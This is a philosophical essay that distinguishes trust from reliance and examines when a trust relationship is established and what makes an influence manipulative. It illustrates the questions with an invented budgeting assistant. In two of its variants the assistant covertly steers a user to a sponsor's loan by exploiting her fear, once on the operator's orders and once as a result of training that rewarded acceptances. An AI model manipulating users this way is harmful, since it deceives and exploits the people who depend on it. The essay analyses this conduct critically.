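# When Deliberate Manipulation Breaches Trust Between People and Technology

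## What is the difference between trusting and merely relying?

Trust is an attitude that a person takes towards someone she depends on. Philosophers have studied it mostly as something between people, but people also depend on technology when they follow a navigation system's directions, ask a chatbot about a rash, or let an app move money between their accounts, and many would say they trust it. Manipulation, roughly, is influencing someone through a fault in what she believes, feels or chooses. A person who depends on a source of advice is open to manipulation through it. When a friend or a doctor exploits that dependence, most people would call it a breach of trust. Manipulation through software is harder to classify, partly because it is unclear whether the user ever trusted the software or only relied on it, as she relies on a lift to stop at the right floor.

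The trustor is the one who trusts, and the trustee is the one she trusts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out, trust is the trustor's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. Hardly anyone trusts another person with everything. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation. For Russell Hardin, A trusts B to do X. In Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), from which much of the later debate descends, A trusts B with some valued thing C.

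The third term determines what counts as a failure. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but nobody trusted him with the decor, so he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. She also imagines a stranger in a library who harmlessly seizes a reader from behind to teach her to be more careful. The reader had trusted the strangers around her with her peace and safety that afternoon, not with her long-term safety. So a trustee can fail by doing too much, even if he does it for the other person's good.

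Some philosophers think that plain "A trusts B" comes first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports two of their arguments: Paul Faulkner's, that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind, and one by Jacobo Domenicucci and Richard Holton, that nobody analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for her something-or-other, so why do it to trust? The three-place form seems the better fit for most technology, which people usually pick up in order to get something done. (A chatbot that someone keeps for company may be an awkward case.)

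### Reliance, and what trust adds

Relying on someone requires less than trusting them. *The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) adopts Holton's formula, on which you rely on someone to do something when you work into your plans the supposition that they will do it. You need not be sure that they will. You can also rely on things that are not people, such as the weather or a chair.

Baier's first example gives a reason to think that trust is more than reliance. Someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits, and they may be right to. They still rely on other people but have stopped trusting them, because on Baier's account trust is reliance on others' good will towards us, as distinct from their habits, fears or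 self-interest. Good will and self-interest are often mixed in ordinary life, since a shopkeeper can care about both his profits and his customers' safety.

Baier's best-known example concerns Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (Kelsall, 2024) explains this by saying that Kant did not know of their dependence and had never accepted it, so they had no right to expect anything of him. Baier needs a further reason, since she allows that people sometimes trust a person who does not know it. For her, what matters is that the neighbours were counting on his habits and not on his good will. The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about software, because a company that advertises an assistant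 as being on the user's side has accepted the user's dependence, whether or not a program can have good will.

Holton's example of a confidence trickster shows that relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust. The trickster relies on his victim, and he may well rely on her good will, since her kindness will get him the money, but he does not trust her. If she saw through him and refused to pay, he would be annoyed, but he could hardly complain that she had betrayed him. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires. Holton proposes that the trustor must regard the other as a responsible agent, someone it makes sense to resent or to thank. Much manipulation resembles the trickster example, in that one party trusts and the other merely relies on that trust.

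The neighbours and the trickster have no grounds to complain of betrayal, and Baier turned this into a test. Those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", whereas those who merely rely can only be disappointed. Kelsall illustrates the difference with a man who stands in front of his broken-down car, throws up his hands and accuses it of betraying him. The accusation is absurd, but it would not be absurd against the salesman who lied to him about the car. He had predicted that the car would run, but he held the salesman to a standard of honesty.

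The test is what complaint would be fitting, and people's actual feelings do not settle that. Many people swear at their cars, for example, but this does not make a complaint against the car fitting. Likewise, a user who feels betrayed by an app may have a complaint against the app, against the company behind it, or against nobody.

This test needs two qualifications. First, later writers tend to drop the words "or at least let down" and make vulnerability to betrayal the mark of all trust, a habit that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* sets out to correct. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, and a passer-by trusts a stranger to tell her the right time, but it is a stretch to talk of betrayal if the defender misses the ball or the stranger gets the time wrong. Hieronymi does use the word for small matters, but says she is using it in a somewhat technical sense. The shorter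 version of the test is therefore too strong, and the original wording is safer. Second, there is what philosophers call therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car half expecting him to misuse it, in the hope that this will make him more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible exception, since parents who foresaw the misuse are perhaps only disappointed.

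Some philosophers reject the picture more thoroughly. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, for instance a ladder to hold their weight. Kelsall keeps the distinction but denies that trust is a kind of reliance. In his example, a woman who needs a cat sitter has two friends who are equally fond of cats and equally competent, and she asks the one who lives on her street. She relies only on that friend, but it would be odd to say that she does not trust the other. This seems right about trust as an attitude, but it matters less for breaches of trust, because the friend she did not ask has had no chance to neglect the cat.

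Researchers who study how people use AI distinguish trust from reliance slightly differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Trust is therefore an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) drew on interviews with students, and on recordings of them thinking aloud, as they weighed answers from human experts and from AI systems. The students trusted the human experts more but relied more on the AI systems. The paper's explanation is that trust followed the students' view of how good a source's knowledge was, while reliance followed social factors, roughly how easy the source was to approach. This is qualitative evidence about one kind of setting, but it is a reason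 not to take heavy use of a system as a sign that its users trust it.

### The room a trustor leaves

Baier initially defines trust as accepting that someone could hurt you, through malice or indifference, while being confident that they won't. This vulnerability is hard to avoid, because anyone in a position to look after something can generally also damage it. For example, a surgeon needs a knife to help a patient and could use it to harm them.

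The trustee also needs discretion, meaning room to judge how to look after what is entrusted. Even a child sent to post a letter has some. One of the journal's reviewers had offered this case to Baier as a counterexample, and she replied that mailboxes in Washington are sealed on Inauguration Day as a security precaution. The parents trust a child who finds the mailbox sealed to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge.

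The more discretion a trustee has, the harder it is to tell when he has failed, because a bad result may be an honest misjudgement or an abuse that he passes off as one. A plumber who acts against his customer's interests can pretend that he was doing his best, keep her trust, and so get the chance to harm her again. Baier concludes that trust makes us especially vulnerable to harm we have not noticed yet and to disguised ill will, and that part of what we trust people to do is not to mislead us about how they have used their discretion. This is probably the paper's most useful point for the question of manipulation, because it means that a trustee can fail the trustor both in what he does with her affairs and in the account he gives of it.

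A trustor can protect herself by watching more closely, but past some point she is no longer trusting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows in a second car, which no longer looks like trust. Other precautions, such as buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, seem compatible with trusting him. Nobody has said exactly where the line falls, but a trustor who closes off every opportunity for bad behaviour has gone back to relying on her own vigilance.

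Trust also affects what a person believes. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), which applies these distinctions to social robotics, quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who says that we rely on someone because of what we already believe about them, whereas trusting someone can lead us to believe new things. This is much of the reason trusted advice is useful, but it also gives a manipulator the chance to instill a belief without arguing for it.

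Baier (1991), in *Trust*, a pair of lectures, returns to discretion through a John Updike story. A father coaxes his small son to jump into a swimming pool, fails to catch him, and then pulls him out. The mother slaps the father. Baier remarks that anyone could count on the mother to attack whoever endangered her child, as they could count on a mother cat or a well-programmed robot, yet the boy goes on trusting his father. For Baier, trusting someone means letting them decide how, in some matter, one's welfare is best served, and being willing to wait a while for an account of what they did. A predictable reaction is therefore not enough to make someone trustworthy. The robot has a fixed response to a fixed trigger, whereas an assistant that chooses which of forty loans to show a user is at least doing a job that calls for discretion, whether or not it has any in Baier's sense.

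### Manipulation, and an invented case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the subject with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is not willing to use force. He might instead charm her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or heighten her fears about her own plan. People commonly call such tactics manipulation and distinguish them from both rational persuasion and coercion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds deception as a third related concept.

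This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion but doesn't define it, since some influences may be none of the three. Someone who counted every influence other than persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also held that manipulation is always wrong, would have to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a radical conclusion that few would accept. Tighter definitions exist but conflict with one another, and the rough distinction is enough to set out a case.

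In this invented case, Ana has spent a year using a budgeting assistant, an app that reads her bank transactions and answers questions in a chat window. It has been right about her bills often enough that she has stopped keeping her own spreadsheet. One month she is short of money and asks it about taking out a loan. Here are four things that might happen next.

1. The assistant miscalculates. It gets her monthly repayments wrong and recommends a loan that she cannot afford.
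2. The assistant recommends a loan from a sponsor, a lender that pays to appear in the app, and labels the recommendation as sponsored.
3. The company that operates the app has instructed the assistant to steer users to the sponsor's loan. The assistant steers Ana to it, hides the reason, and plays on her fear of missing the rent.
4. The assistant does just what it does in variant 3, but nobody asked for it. During training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, they rewarded conversations that ended with the user accepting an offer, and steering of this kind produced acceptances.

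Ana relies on the assistant in all four variants, since she has planned her month around it. What she entrusts to it depends on how she uses it. If she uses it as a calculator, she hands over sums that she could check. If she asks which loan to take, she leaves it a choice, and she cannot see how it makes that choice. The label in variant 2 lets her discount the recommendation or look elsewhere. Variants 3 and 4 have no such label, and they put pressure on her fear, which is one of Irving's tactics. She cannot tell those two apart because the words on her screen are the same. They differ only in what the people behind the app meant to happen.

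By Baier's test, the answer depends on whether Ana trusted the assistant or merely relied on it. If she merely relied on it, as the neighbours relied on Kant, then a bad loan can disappoint her but not let her down in any of the four variants, however angry she is when she finds out. If she trusted it, or trusted the company through it, then she may have been let down in at least some of the variants, and it should be possible to say by whom.

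## When has a trust relationship been established?

Whether anyone let Ana down depends on whether she had trusted the app, or the company through it, in a way that put someone under an obligation to her. The word "trust" is too ambiguous to settle this. It can mean an attitude, such as Ana's confidence in the assistant's answers, or an action, such as signing for a loan because the assistant recommended it. It can also mean a relationship in which the trustee owes her something.

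Philosophers commonly treat trust as a compound of an attitude and an action, as Kelsall notes, but people can have either without the other. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a friend accused of an important mistake says she is innocent and asks you to trust her. She wants you to believe her, and once you do, trusting her requires no further action. If you privately doubted her but acted as though she were innocent, you would only be giving her the benefit of the doubt. People can also act without the attitude, as in a game where a drama student stands in a circle of others, closes her eyes and falls backwards for them to catch her. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them while quite unsure that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that she then entrusts her body to them, which is a trusting thing to do but falls short of fully trusting them.

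Trusting someone, whether in attitude or in action, does not guarantee that the trustee owes anything. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, distinguishes feeling betrayed from actually being betrayed. Someone can mistakenly feel that another person has wronged her because she should never have expected what she did of him. Trust is established, in the sense that matters for a breach, once the trustee's failure could wrong the trustor and not only disappoint her.

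This is less than some philosophers mean by a trusting relationship. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, reserves that phrase for two people who trust each other and care for each other, as friends do. He contrasts it with Aisha trusting Brett to pick up the children from school, which shows a kind of respect for him but need not involve that closeness. Brett would still wrong her if he agreed to go and then didn't bother. So trust can be established in only one direction and for a single errand.

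### What the main accounts require

Most of the philosophical work is about the attitude of trust and bears only indirectly on the relationship. The main argument for Baier's appeal to good will is that it explains why people can fittingly complain of betrayal. If I was counting on you to care about me, your indifference is a failure towards me. Simpson reports a counterexample from Onora O'Neill, in which a patient trusts a doctor to use proper professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds him irritating. Baier could answer that good will may be minimal, and that a doctor who takes proper care of an irritating patient shows that much. But Karen Jones, who once held a goodwill account herself, came to think that stretching the term this way makes it meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worried that a broad notion of good will would cover any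 positive motive, including motives that have nothing to do with the trustor.

Good will also seems insufficient, and not only because of Holton's confidence trickster. Sometimes we don't want other people's trust. You may wish an acquaintance well, and not mind him thinking you kind, but still object when he starts counting on you. Your good will towards him does not mean you have accepted any responsibility to him.

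Holton looks at the trustor instead. He holds that to trust someone is to rely on them while regarding them as a responsible agent, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. He calls this way of regarding someone the "participant stance", an idea he takes from P. F. Strawson. His account can accommodate the irritated doctor because it doesn't require the trusted person to have a particular motive. Katherine Hawley offers a counterexample. Suppose her partner comes to rely on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible agent, and may well be grateful. But he knows that she has never undertaken to cook and would hate dinner to become a matter of trust. If she doesn't cook one evening, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed.

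Simpson gives an opposite case, in which a two-year-old looking forward to her breakfast trusts her father, though she probably lacks the concepts that resentment and responsibility require. For established trust, Hawley's objection is more serious. The partner's readiness to feel betrayed is a fact about him, so it cannot by itself settle what she owes him. Critics such as Jones and Philip Nickel similarly object that Holton's account does not explain when the feeling would be justified, given that people sometimes fail by accident.

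Jones's 1996 account of trust has two elements. The trustor is optimistic that the other person's good will and competence extend to the matter in hand, and she expects him to act because she is counting on him. The second element explains why trust can be unwelcome. An acquaintance who trusts us expects us to respond to his dependence, and we may not want that responsibility. Jones later dropped the requirement of good will but kept the responsiveness. On this version, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. She may do so out of love, duty or conscientiousness, but indifference and ill will are still incompatible with trustworthiness.

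The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Jones's appeal to optimism. If you lend £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts, you may stay wishfully optimistic although he lost your trust years ago. Jones might say that wishing is not the optimism she meant, but then she needs a way to distinguish the two without appealing to a belief that he will pay. The later version faces a different problem, because people cannot respond to a dependence they do not know about, and Baier thinks we trust people all the time who are unaware that we depend on them.

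Of the five accounts, Russell Hardin's relies least on sentiment. A trustworthy person, he thinks, wants his relationship with the trustor to continue, and so "encapsulates" her interests in his own. Trusting him means believing that he is trustworthy in this way. The account is attractive partly because it requires very little insight into anyone's character. It fits a case that Simpson uses against accounts based on warm feeling, in which ruthless business rivals agree to fix prices. The first to raise her prices has to trust the others to follow rather than undercut her, and she does so purely because she has good reason to think they will follow.

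The best counterexample, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He looks after most of their interests but ignores their interest in not being objectified, which does not threaten the relationships so long as the women do not find out. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he did it. Someone who wants to keep a relationship going has a reason to look after the interests whose neglect would end it, but hidden neglect will not end it. A company that wants to keep Ana as a customer therefore has a reason to get her bills right, but much less reason to avoid steering her in ways she will never notice.

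Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it, whatever her motive. The commitment can be explicit or implicit, come with a role, or even be unwelcome. Hawley's argument uses pairs of cases like this one, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A colleague who is a bad judge of quantities always brings too much lunch and lets you eat what is left. If he brings less one day, you go hungry but have no complaint. But suppose you enjoy eating together, he tells you what he plans to make, and you say how much you look forward to it. If he then brings nothing, he probably owes you an apology. Distrust, on this account, involves believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. If you leave a colleague alone because she is busy, you are not relying on her, but you do not distrust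 her either.

Kirton argues against Hawley using a case from the psychiatric literature. After a navy veteran's ship sank, he and others were in the water for about twelve hours before a destroyer reached them. It took the officers off their lifeboats first, although they were already fairly safe. The enlisted men clinging to a raft waited another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. The veteran knew that this was the procedure. Yet being treated as expendable by his own side upset him most in therapy, even more than the attack. On Kirton's reading, he trusted the navy to rescue him even though its commitment was to rescue others first, so trust does not require a matching commitment. It would be ad hoc to invent an implicit commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, and the veteran understood the explicit one. Kirton proposes instead that people need secure attachments to other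 people and to groups, and that to feel betrayed is to feel abandoned.

This case is a strong objection to Hawley's account of the attitude of trust. It is a much weaker objection if the question is what the trustee owes, because Kirton accepts that the rescuers cannot be blamed for a betrayal. Their known commitment to the officers excuses them, though one might still criticise the navy for adopting such a procedure. Commitment therefore still seems a good guide to when trust is established, even if people can feel betrayed without it.

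Another of Kirton's examples shows that a commitment also requires someone who cares whether it is kept. A colleague promises to bring you a CD of his new self-produced album, mistakenly thinking that you care about hearing it. Kirton holds that the promise does not bind your colleague, because you don't care. Even someone who thinks that all promises bind should admit that you would be insincere if you complained of a betrayal.

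Simpson doubts that anyone will find the single attitude these philosophers are looking for. He argues that people stretch the word "trust" to fit new situations, so it sometimes refers to a judgement that follows the evidence and sometimes to a willingness to go beyond it. That would explain why every account has counterexamples. Even if he is right, the narrower question may still be answerable, and Hawley's account comes closest of the five to answering it.

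### Trust that nobody invited

Baier allows that people can be trusted without knowing or wanting it, and that they can trust without being conscious of it. But she suggests that "proper" trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, and that the trustee should have had some opportunity to accept it or warn the trustor off. Philosophers who share Jones's later view are stricter. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, for instance, require the trustor to make it clear to the trustee that she is counting on him.

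Hawley's position lies between these. The trustee must have a commitment, but he need not know who is relying on it. In her example, your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, and you rely on that promise. He made the promise to your daughter and may not have thought about you, but Hawley counts your reliance as trust. If he forgets about her and leaves early, your daughter has the stronger complaint, though he seems to have let you down as well.

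Trusting someone is not enough to put him under an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who trusts a mere acquaintance to be his friend, and someone who trusts another person to hide a murder. Neither trustee breaks an obligation by declining. Matthew Bennett's *Demoralising Trust* attributes to Marc Cohen and John Dienhart the view that trustors take themselves to be entitled to something because they have entrusted it to the other person. Trustors may well think this, but these cases suggest that entrusting something doesn't by itself create an entitlement to it. Zac Cogley's alternative, that the entitlement comes from the relationship between the two people, better explains the first case, since a mere acquaintance doesn't owe someone what a friend would.

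A trustee can take on a commitment without making a promise. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, considers it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong, and treats breaking a promise as one case of this. People can also encourage trust without promising anything. On Hawley's account, too, we can acquire commitments through convention and mutual expectation unless we warn people not to rely on us. The lunch companion, for example, never made an explicit promise. A company that has never heard of Ana may still have encouraged people like her to take its assistant's advice, and if it has, it can't claim that she trusted it uninvited.

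### Strangers

People sleep on trains among strangers and walk past them in dark streets. Baier points out that soldiers even trust their enemies not to fire on a white flag. Margaret Urban Walker calls this background confidence "default trust". On her account, trusting people means holding them responsible, which involves expecting them to act as they should and not just predicting what they will do. They can meet that expectation out of good will, pride in their role, fear of penalties or other motives, so a passenger who falls asleep doesn't need to work out how her neighbours feel about her.

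Hardin's account applies less well to passengers who will never meet again, because they have no relationship to preserve and it is hard to see whose interests they would encapsulate. Kirton thinks attachment plays a role even among strangers, because most of us need to feel that we belong to a wider group, and a stranger's treatment of us can suggest that we do not matter to that group.

Anyone who robs the sleeping passenger wrongs her, but he would have wronged her just as much if she had lain awake suspecting everyone in the carriage, because his duty not to steal does not come from her trust. A stranger who answers a request for directions, however, accepts a small responsibility to tell the truth or to say that he doesn't know the way. If he makes up a route for fun, he abuses trust that he accepted by answering, even though the two met less than a minute ago.

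Simpson uses a stranger's point of view to show how quickly a trust relationship forms. If a stranger sincerely and knowledgeably tells you the way to the station, and you thank her and then ask the person next to her the same question, you slight her by implying that she was insincere or incompetent. It makes sense for her to feel insulted only if she had offered you something that called for trust.

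### When there is no alternative, or little hope

Baier's customers at the shop with the poisoned food rely on the shop without trusting it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues more generally that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. If a valley has only one doctor, that is an excellent reason to rely on him, but it doesn't bear on whether he is honest. Hieronymi similarly concludes that the more someone has to lean on the usefulness or necessity of trusting, the less she trusts. In her example, you have agreed to meet a friend at a restaurant, and later you learn that all his other friends are celebrating that evening at his favourite place. You doubt that he will come, but you go anyway. When he arrives and hears the story, he could reasonably complain that you doubted him, even though you turned up.

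People who lack alternatives may still trust. An infant, for example, may trust its parents even though it did not choose them. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explains that by calling trust "accepted vulnerability" she did not mean that it must begin with a voluntary act of acceptance, or that the possibility of betrayal must cross the trustor's mind. Adults, too, depend on others for most of what they value, because nobody can look after all of it alone. The patient in the valley may trust his doctor completely. That depends on whether he has confidence in the doctor or would leave at once if a second one set up nearby.

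A doctor owes a patient an honest diagnosis even if the patient has no confidence in him. Kirton, following Hawley, argues that people can betray those who distrust them. Judas betrayed Jesus even though Jesus distrusted him. Someone who suspects her partner of cheating still has a complaint if she turns out to be right. A trustee who has made a commitment is still bound by it when the other person no longer trusts him, though it may be odd to call breaking it a breach of trust.

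Therapeutic trust, like that of the parents who lend their teenager the car, raises the opposite difficulty, because the trustor acts trustingly without much confidence. Holton gives the example of a shopkeeper who puts a man convicted of petty theft on the till. She cannot be sure he won't steal, but if everyone drew the obvious conclusion from his past, he could never rejoin society. Simpson adds a scene from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* in which the police bring back Jean Valjean, a former convict who has stolen a bishop's silver. The bishop says there was no theft, gives him the candlesticks too, and tells him not to forget his promise to become an honest man, though Valjean has made no such promise.

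These cases are awkward for Hardin and Hawley, since both require the trustor to believe that the trustee will do what is expected. Hieronymi would say that the shopkeeper entrusts the till to the man without fully trusting him. An account like Walker's explains the parents' case more easily, because they can hold their son to a standard that they doubt he will meet.

Whether a trust relationship exists seems to depend less on what the trustor expects than on what the trustee has committed to. A teenager who takes the keys after agreeing to be home by midnight owes his parents that, even if they doubt he will do it and so might not be shocked if he were late. Valjean's position is less clear, because he takes the silver and leaves without saying anything. Simpson describes the bishop as trusting him twice, first by giving him the silver on the strength of the promise and then by trusting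 that he will make the promise his own. Until Valjean does so, it is probably better to say that the bishop has offered him trust than that Valjean has broken or kept it.

### Does the trust have to be justified, and does it take time?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when, for example, the trustor has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy. Trust need not be either for someone to breach it. If people could breach only well-grounded trust, there would be hardly any breaches, because most people who breach trust did not deserve it. If trust had to rest on good evidence, nobody could betray the gullible, which would be strange. Simpson describes a client who stays with a financial adviser who mis-sold him a product for the commission, because the adviser has an excellent network. The client may be foolish to take the adviser's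 word about the next trade, but if the adviser lies about it, he has still abused the client's trust.

The trustor needs a reason to think that the trustee has accepted responsibility for the matter, which is different from evidence that he will do what is expected. The shopkeeper has little evidence that her new cashier is honest, but she is entitled to his honesty because he accepted the job. Kant's neighbours had excellent evidence of when he would take his walks, but this did not entitle them to anything from him.

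Trust can also fail without anyone doing wrong. Bennett argues that when we trust people, we expect them to be motivated by a commitment, which need not be moral and may be to another person, a project or a value. Such commitments sometimes lapse, as when one friend changes and the friendship fades. The other friend may find this as painful as a betrayal but have no grounds for a moral complaint. So whether a disappointment in a trusting friendship is a breach depends on what the friend had undertaken to do.

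A trust relationship can form quickly. Kirton describes two people, John and Maria, who are too busy with an essay deadline to buy dinner. John knows that his flatmate Elis is going shopping and will put food in the shared fridge, which John can take without Elis noticing. Maria's flatmate Izzy has promised to buy her something. If Izzy forgets, Maria has grounds for complaint after a single promise, whereas John could take Elis's food for years without gaining any. A role can establish the relationship just as quickly, since a doctor owes a new patient honesty at the first appointment.

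Repetition can still matter if it changes what the two people understand between them, as it did with the shared lunches. It can also change what they feel. Kirton mentions couples who agree that their relationship is casual and that both are free to see other people, but who are hurt when one of them does. Their attachment grew even though the agreement hadn't changed. On his view of the veteran, this makes them liable to feel betrayed but does not show that anyone broke a commitment.

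The dispute over whether plain "A trusts B" comes first also bears on when trust is established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the majority view as holding that trusting someone as a person develops out of trusting her with particular things. Hawley, for example, defines trusting someone as a person as relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Simpson thinks that trust in a person is distinct and may be the reason we entrust particular things to her. On either view, a trustee can owe something long before trust in the trustee as a person exists. Over a year, Ana saw evidence that the assistant was good at bills, and she became more dependent on it as she gave up her spreadsheet. What the company owes her depends on what it led her to expect, and it could have owed her that on the first day.

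### Conditions for established trust

The hard cases suggest that a trustee can wrong the trustor by failing her when she depends on him for something and he has taken it on, whether by making a promise, holding a role or encouraging her to depend on him. The accounts differ over how much of this is part of trust itself.

1. The trustor depends on the trustee. Baier, Holton and Hawley require this, since they all treat trust as a form of reliance, and Jones's trustor counts on the other person. For Hardin, a belief that someone is trustworthy is already trust, so dependence is not strictly part of it.

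2. The trustee has discretion in the matter. Baier builds this in when she analyses trusting as entrusting. The others do not make it a separate requirement. Izzy's promise to buy dinner would bind her even if Maria had dictated the shopping list.

3. The trustor expects something of the trustee, in the sense of holding him to it. Walker and the later Jones require this explicitly. Holton's readiness to feel betrayed implies something like it, and Hawley's trustor believes that there is a commitment to be met. Hardin needs only a prediction about the trustee's interests.

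4. The trustee has invited or accepted the trust. None of the five requires this for the attitude, and Baier asks only that proper trust include a chance to refuse. Jones's later account requires the trustee to know that someone is counting on him. Hawley requires a commitment, but a role can impose one that he did not welcome.

5. The trustor acts on her trust. Holton and Hawley come closest to requiring this, because to rely on someone is to build one's plans on them. Hardin does not, and Hieronymi's accused friend is a reason to side with him, since she asks only for belief, and if she is lying she has abused your trust as soon as you believe her.

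## What makes an influence manipulative, and what makes it deliberate?

A company that encourages people like Ana to depend on its assistant owes them something, and manipulating them is one way to fail them. Most people would readily call it manipulation when the company instructs the assistant to steer her covertly to the sponsor's loan. But that version of her case involves a hidden motive, an inflated fear and some pressure to decide, and philosophers disagree about which of these makes an influence manipulative.

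### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The idea applies well to software. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) observes that people in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level, and asks what would happen if the cafeteria were different for each person. Websites and apps already do something like this, using what their operators know about each user. One of his examples is Garmin Connect, an app for fitness trackers. When it detected that someone had walked less than usual, it offered ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. A user who took the advertisement for health advice would not have known that anyone was selling her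 something.

The account also explains what is troubling about such influence, since people cannot think critically about an influence they have not noticed. But much manipulation is done in the open. Parents whose teenager nags them for a new phone know exactly what he is doing and why. Guilt trips and peer pressure are usually just as obvious. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, adds that people sometimes cooperate in their own emotional manipulation.

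Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulators hide their intentions. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while plotting to ruin him, but it doesn't obviously fit the teenager. Bělohrad discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a wife who admits that she wants to keep her husband at home by acting seductively. Bělohrad replies that she can be explicit because she is certain her husband can't resist. That may explain her openness, but it doesn't show that she has hidden anything.

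### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposed an account of manipulation that does not require secrecy. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's levers away from these settings.

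Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. In one of Noggle's cases, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack reminds her of her job so that he can bully her into agreeing while she is anxious. What he says is true but irrelevant to the holidays. Similarly, Ana's fear of missing the rent is relevant to whether she should borrow but not to which lender she should choose, so raising it to rush her into choosing without comparing lenders is manipulative in the same way.

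It is often unclear how anxious or angry someone ought to be, so Noggle makes the influencer's own opinion the standard. He compares manipulation to lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, while an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. On his account, no technique is manipulative in itself. A vivid description of starving children is manipulative if the speaker wants his listener to feel more than he thinks the situation warrants, but it is moral persuasion if he only wants her to give their suffering its proper weight.

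An odd consequence is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this and adds that such a person may be doing something worse than manipulation. Jason Hanna avoids the problem by asking whether the belief or emotion is objectively faulty, but this requires an objective standard for emotions, which Noggle doubts anyone can supply.

Peer pressure is a more serious counterexample. Suppose a boy takes up smoking because his friends will mock him if he doesn't. He may be right that they will, and there is nothing inappropriate about disliking mockery, so it is hard to say what mistake they have tricked him into making. Noggle treats sulking as an attempt to make the sulker's wishes seem more important than they are, and sometimes it is. But a friend who gives in just to end the sulking may not be misled about how important those wishes are.

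### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King use "manipulation" for influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a patient takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor has made it clear that refusing would be upsetting. The doctor hasn't persuaded him, but he could still refuse, though it would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist them. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail usually aren't that strong.

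Not all manipulation is pressure, however. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello through insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form manipulation can take.

### Attempts at a single account

In 1978, Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which is close to saying that it is either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the cases, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

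Noggle (2020) suggests in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target gives in against her own better judgement (akrasia, or weakness of will). In a 2025 book he defends the Mistake Account, on which manipulating people means inducing them to make mistakes. A victim of trickery acquires a faulty belief or feeling, and a victim of pressure makes a choice that she thinks is wrong. A boy whose friends pressure him into smoking when he believes he shouldn't has made a mistake of this kind, even if they told him nothing false.

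In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on manipulation, Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing, and he cites Shlomo Cohen's doubts. One reason for doubt is that the parents may buy the phone because they have calmly decided that an end to the nagging is worth the price. They would then be acting on their better judgement, although their son has behaved exactly as he would have if they had caved in. Noggle could appeal to what the son was trying to bring about, but a nagging teenager probably doesn't care whether his parents give in out of weakness or because they think it best.

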